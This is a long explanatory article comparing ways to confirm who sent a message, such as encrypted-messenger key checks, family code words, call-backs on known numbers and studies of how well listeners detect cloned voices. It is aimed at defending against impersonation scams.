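| Apple iMessage | Nothing | Turn the feature on, and have the contact do the same | An alert in the conversation |
| Google Messages | Nothing | Scan each other's QR codes | "Keys no longer verified", if a verified key changes |

WhatsApp's check starts when the user opens the page showing the 60-digit code. If it fails, Meta recommends comparing the codes by hand. The automatic check is especially useful in groups, because a group of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs, each with its own code. WhatsApp handles tens of thousands of key changes a minute, so it adds them to its directory in batches. It publishes a proof for each batch, which anyone can check with free software.

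Cloudflare has audited the WhatsApp directory since September 2024, according to The Next Web. Cloudflare says its job is to guarantee that each version of the directory is valid and that there is only one of each version. Galicer and colleagues report that when WhatsApp failed to publish new versions on schedule, the backlog made the proofs six times larger, which was more than the auditor could handle. Cloudflare resumed signing after the incident. The engineers said that despite such problems, nobody had corrupted the log or the auditor. Gaps like this are a practical reason to allow auditors some delay, even though the delay gives an attacker time.

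Apple's Contact Key Verification needs no further action once both people have turned it on. When the woman messages her sister, her phone checks her sister's keys against the log and shows an alert in the conversation if they don't match. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* lists rare, accurate warnings among its aims, so that users don't have to look for a sign that all is well. The woman therefore doesn't have to think of checking, as she does with Signal's tap. But both sisters must first find the setting, and someone who has never heard of man-in-the-middle attacks has little reason to look for it.

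Apple also borrowed from CONIKS. A small percentage of iMessages carry hashes from the log in their encrypted part, so that phones can compare their versions of the log without relying on Apple. The company launched the system with only an internal auditor and promised details of its plans for public auditing in 2024. One reason it gave was the size of the log, which was receiving more than two billion entries a week, about as many as the largest Certificate Transparency logs had received in four years.

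One of Apple's alerts may help with account takeover, situation (b). Each of the sister's devices signs its keys with an account key that only her trusted devices share. Apple's *If you get an alert from iMessage Contact Key Verification* says the woman might see an alert if an unrecognized device joins her sister's account. An intruder who added a device without getting the account key could therefore trigger an alert, but one who took over the whole account, including that key, presumably would not. Apple suggests that a user who gets an alert stop messaging the contact until they can speak by FaceTime or another secure call, or meet in person. It also warns that a faulty device or an outage may cause an alert.

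In Google Messages, users still have to check keys themselves. 9to5Google's *Google Messages adds Key Verifier and spam link detection* reports that Google has made its Key Verifier available to everyone with Android 10 or later. Google's *Android System Key Verifier* explains that both people have to scan each other's codes, and that the tool doesn't work with contacts whose phones run a different operating system, such as iPhones. If a contact's verified keys later change, the contact may have a new phone or SIM card, or an impostor may have persuaded the phone company to move the contact's number to a SIM card that the impostor controls, which is called SIM swapping. The user would have to find out which had happened.

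Song and Kwon propose another automatic check, which depends on people knowing each other. When the woman's phone received a key for her sister, it would compare it with the key stored on the phones of other contacts, such as their mother, without revealing whose key was being checked. In simulations using data from real social networks, the method detected about 97 per cent of attacks among people with fairly close ties, but it worked less well among people with weak ties. No messaging service in the comparison above uses it.

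### What a green tick leaves open

Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* warns that the check "does not verify real-world identity and does not prevent impersonation or account compromise". Yen writes that it doesn't verify who controls a phone number or username. Apple's *Use Contact Key Verification on Mac* similarly says that the feature isn't designed to prevent phishing or other text scams. All of these systems address situation (c), the man in the middle.

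In situation (a), the tick could even mislead the woman. An impostor who opens a Signal account on a new number has a genuine key, and the log records it correctly. If the impostor makes the number visible to everyone, the woman can run the check and see "Encryption verified" for a stranger who claims to be her sister. If her real sister had moved her account to a new number, the woman's phone would probably still have the old one, so she couldn't run the check. If she took the tick as evidence of identity, she would trust the impostor more than her sister.

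In (b), if an impostor registers the sister's account on another phone, the log records the new key as an ordinary change. The woman can then get a tick for the impostor's key, and only her sister can tell her that someone else made the change. The tick is no more help than matching safety numbers when the impostor uses the sister's own phone or a linked device, or in (d).

The check also needs the contact's phone number, even though Signal lets people find each other by username alone. TechFinitive's *Signal adds automatic key verification to help prevent Person-in-the-Middle attacks* criticizes making users choose between this check and keeping their numbers private. That choice matters to a journalist with a secret source, but sisters usually have each other's numbers.

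The Next Web raises the concern that Cloudflare now audits both WhatsApp and Signal, but considers Trail of Bits a good answer for Signal. Anyone may audit WhatsApp, but few organizations do so. Galicer and colleagues blame a shortage of expertise, the variety of designs and the cost of checking such large logs. Users who don't want to trust any auditor can switch off Signal's automatic check and compare safety numbers instead.

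None of these accounts of Signal's feature includes the number of people who have used it. The button for checking a contact automatically is on the same screen as the safety number, so people who never opened that screen before are unlikely to find it. They still benefit because their phones automatically check their own entries and could detect a false key that a friend has already accepted.

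## Do code words and private questions work?

A key check can't show who is using an account, but a secret that only two people share might. The woman and her sister could agree on a code word in advance, or the woman could ask a question that only her sister should be able to answer. A random code word is almost impossible to guess, so an impostor has to steal it or trick someone into saying it. Private questions are much weaker, especially against an impostor who can read the sisters' old messages. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, 7 to 20 per cent of people said they had a code word. No published trial seems to have tested whether people use one when it matters.

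### How hard a code word is to guess

Families used code words long before AI. In Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*, the editor Allison Parshall recalls having one as a child, in case a stranger turned up at school and claimed her family had sent them.

Suppose the sisters pick a word at random from a list of 2,000, and the woman allows three guesses. An impostor who has the list but doesn't know the word succeeds with probability

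3 / 2,000 = 0.0015

or 0.15 per cent. Suppose too that the real sister remembers the word 80 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.0015, or about 530. If the chance that the text about the rent is genuine starts at 20 per cent, as before, the right word raises it to more than 99 per cent.

A wrong answer is weaker evidence, because people forget. The sister would get the word wrong 20 per cent of the time and a guessing impostor nearly always would, so a wrong answer lowers the chance that the text is genuine from 20 per cent to about 5. If the message came from her usual account, and the odds that it was genuine were a thousand to one before the question, they would still be about 200 to 1 after a wrong answer.

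A code word can help in situation (b), where comparing keys can't, because a thief with the sister's unlocked phone has her keys but doesn't know what she has memorized. A code word also helps in (d), because a sister who asked a chatbot to write her text still knows the word.

The arithmetic is for a random word, but people usually want a memorable one. One couple at Scientific American chose a pet name, and another editor's family chose something from a funny story about a parent's childhood. Inside jokes, which the BBC (2026) calls a safe bet, are safe against a stranger, but ten years of family chat contains many of them. A model that had read the chat could list the most likely ones, and three guesses might be enough.

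### Getting the word without guessing

If a family agrees on a safe word by text, anyone who takes over one of their accounts can search for it. The claim by WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET, that a scammer "would have no way of finding out" the word therefore doesn't always hold. Tanya Lewis of Scientific American suggested a secret question and answer to her family, but a relative immediately blurted out the answer in a group text, and they had to think of another.

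Official advice conflicts on how to share a code word. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* recommends sharing it in person or through an encrypted channel. *Safe Phrases*, a campaign by the British bank Starling, recommends sharing it in person and writing it only on paper, if at all. Starling's advice is better against account takeover, because encryption protects a message in transit but leaves it readable in the chat on both phones.

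Theft of the code word matters far more than guessing. If one impostor in 20 has found out the word, the likelihood ratio drops from about 530 to 16, and the right word raises the chance that the text is genuine to only 80 per cent. Choosing the word from a longer list would barely raise that chance.

An impostor can also ask for the word. When the woman asks for it, the impostor might reply, "How do I know it's you? You say it first." If she does, the impostor can repeat it to her or use it the next day on the sisters' mother. Security engineers call this reuse of a captured secret a replay. Starling tells people to change the phrase from time to time, and immediately if they think it is no longer private, but a woman who believes she has just spoken to her sister has no reason to think it needs changing.

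In a relay, the impostor gets the code word from the real sister while the woman waits. The impostor poses as the sister and asks the woman for money. When the woman asks for the code word, the impostor poses as her and texts the sister, "I've had a strange message from you. What's our word?" If the sister answers, the impostor passes it on. This works no matter how random the word is, but the impostor has to convince both sisters at about the same time.

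### Who speaks first

The sisters can prevent much of this by agreeing that whoever receives a request asks for the word and whoever made the request gives it. The woman therefore never says it first. Her sister says it only when she has asked for something herself, so she would refuse to give it in reply to the impostor's text in the relay.

A question with an agreed answer works better than a single code word. The sisters might decide that the answer to "Did you ever mend the blue kettle?" is "Only on Thursdays". An impostor who doesn't realize the question is a test will probably say yes or no. If the woman asks for "the code word" instead, the impostor knows it is a test and can claim to be too upset to remember. Each sister should also have a different question to answer, so that an impostor who coaxes the woman's answer out of her can't use it to pose as her sister.

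Even a perfect answer doesn't rule out a man in the middle, situation (c), because it really does come from the sister.

### A code that changes every 30 seconds

A stranger could overhear a family's fixed code word, or a trusted friend could give it away. *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026), by the anoni.net community, describes a blogger's alternative. Everyone in the family scans the same QR code into an authenticator app, the kind that generates codes for signing in to websites. The QR code contains a secret key, which each phone combines with the current time to calculate a six-digit number. All the phones show the same number, and it changes every 30 seconds.

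Ben Guarino of Scientific American uses this method with his brother. One asks, "Hey, buddy, what's your number?" The other reads out the first three digits, and the one who asked then reads out the last three. Each has shown the other that he has the key. An impostor has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing either half.

Nobody has to remember the number, and someone who overhears it can't reuse it a minute later. A quick impostor could still relay it, though. If the impostor has the sister's unlocked phone, the method is worse than a memorized word, because the app may be on the phone. And if the whole family shares one key, as the blogger proposes, the right number shows only that the caller has the key, not which relative is calling.

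### Comparing a secret without saying it

Software can prevent both the relay and the man in the middle by comparing the word without either sister sending it. In *Improved User Authentication in Off-The-Record Messaging*, Alexander and Goldberg (2007) added this feature to Off-the-Record Messaging (OTR), a 2004 system for encrypting chats between computers. They wanted people who knew nothing about cryptography to be able to check whom they were talking to.

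The method solves what mathematicians call the socialist millionaires' problem, in which two millionaires want to find out whether they are equally rich without revealing anything else about their wealth. Each sister types the code word, and her computer turns it into a large number, *x* for the woman and *y* for her sister. Both computers also choose secret random numbers and exchange values calculated from them. According to *Off-the-Record Messaging Protocol version 3*, these values are powers of a fixed number *g*, reduced to the remainder after division by a 1,536-bit prime. Calculating such a power is easy, but working back from the result to the exponent is impractical. In effect, the computers then check whether

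*g*^(*k* × (*x* − *y*)) = 1

where *k* is a product of random numbers from both computers, so neither of them knows it. If the words are the same, *x* − *y* is zero, and any number to the power of zero is 1. If the words differ, the result looks random and reveals nothing more about either word.

An impostor who takes part therefore learns only whether one guess was right. To guess again, the impostor has to rerun the check, and the woman sees each failure, so even a short word is safe. If the computers exchanged hashes of the word instead, an impostor could hash all 2,000 words on the list and find the match instantly.

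The numbers *x* and *y* also depend on the sisters' public keys. If there is a man in the middle, the two computers hold different keys, so the check fails even though both sisters typed the same word. The attacker can't pass the check by relaying messages between them. But an impostor can still ask one of the sisters for the word in an ordinary text, and no protocol can stop her from sending it.

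People seem to find this kind of check easier than comparing keys, as the participants in the small ChatSecure experiment did. But Signal, WhatsApp, iMessage and Google Messages all rely on codes, scans or key logs, probably in part because the check requires the two devices to exchange several messages. That suited two people chatting at their computers better than it suits phones that may be offline for hours. The sisters would also need to have agreed on a secret, whereas an app can show a safety number to any two users.

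### Questions that only the real person can answer

A private question needs no preparation, so the woman could use one today. Most of the evidence on such questions comes from websites that used to ask for a mother's maiden name or a first school when people forgot their passwords.

Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009), in *It’s no secret*, tested the questions that AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were using in March 2008. Participants answered the questions, and people they knew then tried to guess the answers. *Are Your “Secret Questions” Too Easily Answered?* reports that there were 130 participants. Acquaintances whom the participants wouldn't have trusted with their passwords guessed 17 per cent of the answers, and people they did trust guessed 28 per cent. Participants forgot 20 per cent of their own answers within six months. When people wrote their own questions, strangers could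 still answer 15 per cent of them within five attempts, according to Dark Reading's *Study*.

With those figures, the sister is about 4.7 times (0.8 / 0.17) as likely to answer correctly as an acquaintance posing as her. A right answer would raise the chance that the text is genuine from 20 to 54 per cent, which is useful but not enough to justify sending £400.

*Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau and colleagues, 2015) used far more data, analysing hundreds of millions of answers and millions of attempts to recover Google accounts. Today's *'Father's middle name?' Security questions aren't too secure, Google study says* reports that an attacker had a one in five chance of guessing an English speaker's favourite food on the first try. About 40 per cent of English-speaking users in the United States couldn't recall their answers when they needed them. Some people gave false answers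 to make them harder to guess, but chose such predictable ones that the answers became easier to guess overall.

The forgetting rates for web forms are probably too high for a conversation between sisters. The woman can choose a question that no website would ask, accept an answer in different words and ask a follow-up. Her sister doesn't have to remember what she typed into a web form three years ago.

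The guessing rates may be too low, because impostors can look up the answers. In 2008, someone broke into Sarah Palin's Yahoo account by answering questions, including one about where she had met her husband. Benda (2026) told the US Senate's committee on ageing that scammers can find personal details through social media, obituaries, data brokers and breached accounts, and may know relatives' names or details of a recent trip. People also give such details away. AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* reports that about half of 1,696 US adults take online quizzes or surveys or download free apps on social media, any of which can collect the answers to security questions.

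An impostor who has taken over the sister's account can answer even more of the questions, because the message history probably contains the name of the childhood dog, the hotel in Cornwall and the reason nobody invites Uncle Pete. A model can find these details in seconds. If such an impostor could answer 70 per cent of the woman's questions, her sister would be only about 1.1 times as likely as the impostor to answer correctly, so a right answer would be almost no evidence that the message came from her sister.

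So the woman should ask about something that neither she nor her sister has written down, such as what they argued about in the car on Sunday. Questions about the present can also help, as they did when participants in Shi and colleagues' study asked about conditions where their friend was. But she can't be sure what her sister has told other people in writing. If the impostor can read everything on her sister's phone, they may find the argument described in a message to a friend.

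Private questions are also a poor substitute for a forgotten code word, because an impostor who doesn't know the word can claim to have forgotten it and get an easier question instead. The National Cybersecurity Alliance suggests private questions as a secondary check. WeLiveSecurity recommends calling back if someone forgets the word, but offers a family question as an alternative.

### How many families have a code word

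Two banks and a security company have published figures: CommBank in *How good are Australians at spotting an AI-powered deepfake scam?* (2026), BNZ in *AI scam fears drive shift in New Zealanders’ online behaviour* (2025) and Malwarebytes in *Face Value* (2026).

| Sponsor | Respondents | Sponsor's wording | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommBank | 1,988 Australians, September 2025 | Have set up a safe word with loved ones | 20% |
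| BNZ | New Zealanders, 2025 (number not given) | Have set up family safe words with loved ones | 7% |
| Malwarebytes, report | 1,500 adults in the US, UK, Germany, Austria and Switzerland, March 2026 | Have created a family code word | 18% |
| Malwarebytes, press release | The same survey | Have created a family codeword | 13% |

The two Malwarebytes figures can't both be right for the same group of people, and neither Malwarebytes' press release (2026) nor its report explains the difference. The gap between Australia and New Zealand is also suspicious, because the two countries are similar and the banks published their figures within two months of each other. Much of that gap may come from how the banks asked the question.

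All three sponsors have an interest in the subject. The banks were publicizing their own fraud protection, and Malwarebytes sells security software, so it benefits from a finding that people are worried but unprepared. Respondents may also claim precautions they haven't taken. In CommBank's survey, 20 per cent said they had a code word, but 67 per cent had never discussed AI scams with relatives or friends. Unless many families already had a word for some other reason, most of those who had discussed the scams must also have agreed on one, and that proportion seems high.

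Even the lowest figure is evidence that some ordinary people do this, which is more than anyone has shown for comparing safety numbers. Some start without being told to. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study with blind and low-vision people about proving identity, describes one participant's family that adopted code words after fake emergency calls targeted older people they knew. A spoken word suits people who can't easily scan a QR code or study a face on a video call, and who may depend on voices more than others do.

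But many more people meet impostors than have code words. In Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), based on a nationally representative survey of 4,682 US adults, about a third said a scammer had pretended to be someone they knew. Fourteen per cent said a scammer had taken over and used one of their social media accounts. Seventy-four per cent of CommBank's respondents agreed that they should set up a safe word.

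### Whether people ask for it

A code word only helps if someone asks for it. Hany Farid, who studies audio deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that he likes code words, "assuming the callers have the clarity of mind to remember to ask". Jennifer DeStefano, who received a fake kidnapping call in what sounded like her daughter's voice, told a Senate subcommittee that people almost never stop a loved one in despair to check who it is.

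No published experiment appears to have given families a code word and later tested whether they remembered it or asked for it during a convincing call. The nearest evidence is indirect. CNN (2024) reported that Starling surveyed more than 3,000 British adults in August 2024, and 8 per cent said they would send whatever a friend or relative asked for even if the call seemed strange. In CommBank's *Why scams still succeed*, 30 per cent of scam victims said they had suspected a scam and gone ahead anyway. This shows that suspicion alone isn't always enough to make people stop, but not how often it fails, because the figure leaves out everyone who became suspicious and did stop.

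Code words are probably least useful in fake kidnappings, although campaigns often use these as their example. The caller controls who speaks, as Deborah Del Mastro's did. If a mother asks for the code word and hears only a threat, she still can't tell whether the kidnapping is real, because a real kidnapper might refuse too. In a case the BBC describes, a man threatened to murder a woman's son unless she brought $7,500 to a car park. The scam ended when the son's brother reached him at a football game. A code word is more useful when a text asks for rent money, since the recipient can ask for the word and wait for a reply.

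Campaigns promoting code words have gone ahead without a trial of whether they work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, recommended a family password in January 2024. The FBI advised families to create a secret word or phrase that December, and repeated the advice in May and December 2025. *Deepfake Media Scams* (2025), a leaflet the American Bankers Association's foundation produced with the FBI, also recommends code words.

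The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Human vs AI* is a website where visitors try to tell real voices from cloned ones, and can then talk to an AI that may cry or shout at them. The Alliance calls a safe word "your best defense" against AI voice scams, but publishes no figures on how many visitors went on to agree on one or whether the practice helped them later. A simulation like this would be a good way to test whether people remember to ask for the safe word.

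Starling hasn't published a measure of its campaign's effect either, and would struggle to measure it among its own customers, who it says haven't reported AI voice cloning as a problem. Yet 28 per cent of people in its survey believed a voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the past year. Perhaps people don't report calls that fail, or perhaps many mistook ordinary scam calls for AI. The Independent's *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank* pointed out that a safe word could leak and quoted a different campaign, Take Five to Stop Fraud, which urges people to pause before acting.

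Any effect may also fade. In KPMG's *Global Banking Scam Survey 2025* (2025), banks said that scam awareness campaigns work only for a short time, and a family that agrees on a code word after seeing an advertisement may not need it for years. Farid and his wife occasionally ask each other for theirs because they use it so rarely that they could easily forget it.

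## Does calling back on a known number settle the matter?

A call-back needs no code word or other preparation. The woman ignores the new number, calls her sister on the number she has had for years and asks about the rent. If her sister says she didn't send the text, it is a fraud. If her sister says she did, it is almost certainly genuine, unless an impostor also controls the number the woman called. A company can require its staff to call before they send money, but a family has to rely on its members agreeing to do so.

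### Why it works without a secret

An impostor can choose what a message says, when it arrives and sometimes which number appears on the screen, but would find it much harder to control which phone rings when the recipient calls a number she saved five years ago.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an impostor could answer the sister's old number in one case in 200, and that the real sister, if the woman reaches her, always confirms a text she sent. A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 200 and raises the chance that the text is genuine from 20 per cent to 98 per cent, nearly as much as a random code word would.

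A call-back also covers more situations than the other checks. It exposes a stranger writing from a new number (a) and an impostor who has taken over the sister's messaging account but not her phone number (b). If a chatbot wrote the text for the sister (d), she can confirm that she sent it.

The call requires more care in the man-in-the-middle case (c). If the attacker changed only the bank account number, the sister did write about the rent and will say so. The woman should therefore ask her sister to read out the account number, and check it herself against the text she received. If the woman reads it out instead, her sister may agree without checking.

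### When the call reaches the wrong person, or nobody

The simplest mistake is to call a number the impostor supplied. The National Cybersecurity Alliance tells families to use a trusted number, "not the one they called from". Calling through the app can also reach the impostor, because someone who has taken over the sister's account can answer calls to it.

An impostor can also hijack the phone number, usually by tricking the phone company into moving it to the impostor's SIM card, which is called a SIM swap. In 2020, Kevin Lee and colleagues at Princeton tried this on 50 of their own prepaid accounts at five American phone companies and succeeded with 39. Some companies accepted a caller who could name numbers the customer had recently dialled. An attacker can supply such a number after tricking the customer into returning a missed call.

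SIM swapping is particularly bad for call-backs because many messaging accounts depend on the same phone number as the call. Someone who hijacks the sister's number may be able to register her WhatsApp account on another phone, text the woman in the usual thread and then answer when she calls to check. Calling a landline, a work number or a relative who is with the sister would be better.

Such attacks seem rare compared with ordinary impostor texts. The FBI received about 1,000 complaints of SIM swapping in 2024, though some victims never report it. The sister would notice fairly soon, because her phone would lose its signal.

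A more common problem is that nobody answers. The text about the rent says the sister has a new phone and number. If that is true, her old number may be dead, but even if it is false and the old number still works, she could be in a meeting. Suppose the old number is dead if the text is genuine, and that she otherwise answers 60 per cent of calls. An unanswered call is then 2.5 times as likely if the text is genuine (100 per cent against 40), which raises the chance that it is genuine from 20 per cent to only 38. The woman should try another way of reaching her sister or wait, since the rent isn't due until Friday.

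### Why an incoming call proves much less

An impostor who calls the woman controls nearly everything she could use to judge the call. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2025) describes caller ID, the number shown on the recipient's screen, as trivial to fake. The woman's phone may therefore show her sister's name and photo even though the call comes from somewhere else.

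People do trust caller ID. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) made scam calls to 3,000 people at a university and found that a faked caller ID made the scam significantly more successful. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes an experiment with seven pairs of relatives or friends that combined a faked number with a cloned voice. The people who received the calls found the combination highly persuasive, and participants thought it would work especially well for family emergencies.

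A faked caller ID changes only what the recipient sees. If the woman hangs up and dials her sister's number, the call goes to her sister's phone. The impostor can use the cloned voice on that call only if they have also hijacked the number. In the past, an unfamiliar voice could have given the hijacker away, but voice cloning removes that second safeguard.

### Whether listeners can hear a clone

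Researchers ask listeners either whether two recordings are of the same person or whether one recording is of a real person or a machine. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used both questions, with 604 listeners and voice clones of 220 people they didn't know. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 judgments of whether two recordings had the same speaker, using the voices of 100 public figures. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) had 1,768 people classify recordings as real or fake in an online game.

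The table treats each verdict as evidence that the real person is speaking, with likelihood ratios calculated as they were for text messages.

| Experiment | Verdict | Real voice accepted | Fake accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues (medians) | Same person | 100% | 83% | 1.2 |
| Tang and Groh | Same person | 69% | 59% | 1.2 |
| Barrington and colleagues | Real voice | 67% | 39% | 1.7 |
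| Müller and Choong, all systems | Real voice | 64% | 29% | 2.2 |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | Real voice | 64% | 39% | 1.7 |

These ratios are about as low as the ratio of 1.6 for text messages from the best imitator in Shi and colleagues' experiment. A voice used to be better evidence. In Barrington and colleagues' study, listeners typically accepted two real people with similar voices as the same person only 11 per cent of the time, which gives a ratio of about nine. In Tang and Groh's data, where the two speakers had the same sex, age group and broad accent, the ratio was 2.7.

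Listeners have also become more suspicious of real voices. Müller and Choong compared their results with those from the same game in 2021. Accuracy on fakes had barely changed, from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent, but accuracy on real speech had fallen from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. A woman who judges calls by ear may therefore mistake a real call from her sister for a fake. Calling her sister on a known number avoids most of this problem, because she can rely on the number instead of the voice.

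Results are even worse in some tests that use scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people classified 16 such clips and were right 37.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The study was very small, but it agrees with a much larger one. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,100 US adults, who each judged one recording or transcript. Listeners were mostly suspicious of everyone. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary of the results, reports that they identified AI callers about 70 per cent of the time but recognized human callers only 24 to 46 per cent of the time.

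The survey's most effective scenario used a sister's cloned voice in distress, and 36.1 per cent of participants said they would or might do what she asked. They were responding to a recording in a survey, and the voice presumably wasn't their own sister's, so the figure doesn't show how many would pay after a real call. How persuasive participants found the caller predicted compliance better than anything else the team measured, regardless of whether they thought the caller was human or AI.

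### Familiar voices

Most of these listeners didn't know the speakers, so a speaker's sister might do better. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025), in *Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain*, found that people reliably recognize voices they know personally, even though a voice varies from one occasion to the next. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) suggests that a clone that fools strangers may therefore be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker well.

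*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* (2025) offers some support. Forty-seven people rated recordings and clones of a friend's voice, and they tended to find the clones less trustworthy than the recordings or about equally trustworthy. Strangers tended to rate the clones higher. Guo and colleagues found much the same with text. But the listeners were rating how a voice sounded, and someone can find a voice slightly less trustworthy without suspecting a machine.

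Studies conflict on whether knowing a person's voice helps listeners detect a clone of it. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) played real and cloned celebrity interviews to 28 Spanish listeners. The listeners were right 76.7 per cent of the time when they knew the celebrity's voice and 73.9 per cent when they didn't, but the difference wasn't significant. The same paper cites an earlier survey of 200 people in which familiarity raised accuracy from about 50 to 80 per cent. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which people heard a clone of a professor they knew and recognized it as a clone only 37 per cent of the time.

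People know a sister's voice much better than a celebrity's or a professor's. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* used relatives and friends, but seven pairs are too few to estimate how often people would notice a fake voice. The faked number may also have persuaded them as much as the voice did.

Gohsen and colleagues also had thirty people judge newsreaders' voices while doing a simple memory task. The distraction didn't generally make them less accurate. That is mildly reassuring about someone who answers the phone while cooking, but it is little evidence of how well a mother could judge a voice when she thinks her daughter has been kidnapped.

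Software can do better than people. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5 per cent of the time, but they warn that such detectors often fail on unfamiliar cloning systems. Barrington and colleagues say that most detection software analyses recordings afterwards, and that checking a call as it happens is still difficult.

### What a company can make compulsory

An employee doesn't have to judge a voice if the company requires a call-back for every request of a certain kind. Suppose a supplier emails to say that its bank account has changed. A company can require these steps before it pays:

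1. An employee calls the supplier on a number that was on file before the email arrived, and asks the supplier to read out the new account details.
2. A second employee, who hasn't dealt with the sender, checks that the call took place and approves the change.
3. The bank compares the name on the payment with the name on the receiving account.
4. The first payment to the new account waits for a day or two.

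The first step matters most when criminals have read the supplier's mail, as they did in the Ohio fraud, because they probably can't answer the supplier's phone.

A second approver helps only if that person checks independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two employees would miss 30 per cent of frauds. Together they would miss only 9 per cent if they checked separately, but still 30 per cent if the second trusted the first. Brinsa recommends that someone who wasn't on the call confirm the receiving account, using information the callers didn't supply. That would also help against the alleged New York group, which mostly targeted accounting staff with enough authority to approve a large wire transfer.

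Staff may think the chief executive can waive such rules, which gives an impostor posing as the chief executive a way around them. The rules therefore have to apply to the chief executive too. Brinsa adds that a company should support an employee who holds up a payment, even if the caller really was the chief executive. Otherwise the employee risks more by delaying a genuine request than by obeying a false one.

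Banks can carry out the last two steps for companies and families. Britain's largest banks began checking payees' names in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. The customer sees whether the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match, and can usually pay even if it doesn't match.

A name match shows who owns the account, but not whether that person should get the money. If the text asks the woman to pay the rent straight to "my landlord, J. Harris", and a J. Harris is letting the fraudster use his account, the name will match. A mismatch is more useful, though the impostor may have an excuse, such as saying the account belongs to the landlord's wife.

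Delaying a payment gives people time to make the call they skipped. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Deborah Del Mastro's ordeal lasted five hours, so even a one-day delay would have outlasted it. But delays also hold up genuine payments, and they don't help when the bank suspects nothing.

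There are few good public figures on how many firms require these steps or how often staff skip them. The FBI and FTC totals don't help much, because they mainly count money that victims lost. A company whose second approver refuses a false invoice loses nothing and may never report it. A later check can work, as it did when the New York bank's back office stopped the wire, but one case isn't enough to tell how often.

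### Whether training changes what staff do

Companies also train staff to recognize fraud, and researchers have tested this training on a large scale, mainly with simulated phishing emails. An employee who clicks the link in one is usually sent to a page explaining what they missed. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a 15-month trial by Lain and others, published in 2022, with more than 14,000 employees. Voluntary training of this kind didn't help, and in some cases it made people more likely to fall for later emails.

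Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health. They sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. Employees who received training after a mistake failed later tests less often than untrained employees, but the difference was under two percentage points. Most people spent very little time on the training page. Recent completion of the organization's annual security training made no significant difference.

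Some earlier results were more encouraging. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarizes a two-week experiment with 25,579 email users at a South African institution. Of those who reacted insecurely in the first week, 976 didn't do so in the second. This is consistent with short-term learning, but two weeks is too short to show a lasting habit. In another experiment, with 355 students and staff, mindfulness training, which encourages people to pause and think about what a message is asking for, reduced susceptibility more than teaching rules did.

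Practice at listening also helps only a little. Müller and Choong's players learned the right answer after every recording. They were right 67 per cent of the time in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 rounds were right 71 per cent of the time. Practice stopped helping after about 20 rounds. Some of the gain may come from less skilled players giving up early.

These trials measured whether people clicked on links or recognized fakes, not whether they phoned a supplier before changing its bank details, so they don't show that staff would follow a call-back rule. Their results are still a reason to prefer such a rule to more training in spotting fakes, because an employee can follow it without suspecting anything.

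### Families have nobody to enforce the rule

The woman can send £400 without anyone else's approval. Her contacts are her only file of verified numbers, and nobody will check afterwards whether she called. She also knows her sister far better than an accounts clerk knows a supplier, so calling may seem unnecessary or even rude.

A family can still copy parts of what companies do. The sisters could agree to call the old number about any text requesting money, however genuine it sounds. The call would then be routine, and neither would need to take it as an accusation. They could also agree to check with a third relative, as a kind of second approver, before sending more than a certain amount.

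Such an agreement works only if the person who gets the message follows it. A company can set up its payment system so that one employee can't complete a large transfer alone, but most families have no such safeguard. The woman's bank might hold the payment long enough for her to call, but a £400 payment to a landlord may not look suspicious.

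## Do digital signatures and provenance labels show who wrote a message?

The digital signatures and provenance labels in use don't show who wrote a message. A valid one ties the message to an email domain, a key or a piece of software. They arrive with the message, so software can check them before anyone reads it. But most genuine messages between friends and relatives have no signature or label that the reader can see.

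### Two emails that both pass

The woman's friend Tom emails her from tom@farmhouse.example. The part after the @ is the domain. Email dates from a time when security was an afterthought, and a sender can put any address in the From line. Email providers can therefore run three checks, as Länge, Ballreich and colleagues explain in *From Matrix to Metrics* (2026):

1. Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the server. The owner of farmhouse.example publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The woman's provider takes the return address that the sending server supplied, which she normally doesn't see, and looks for the server on that domain's list.
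2. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) checks the contents. Tom's provider signs the email, including its From line, with the domain's private key. The woman's provider fetches the public key from the domain's public records and checks the signature.
3. DMARC, short for Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance, connects those results to the From line. The domain that passed SPF or DKIM has to match the domain that the woman sees. One match is enough.

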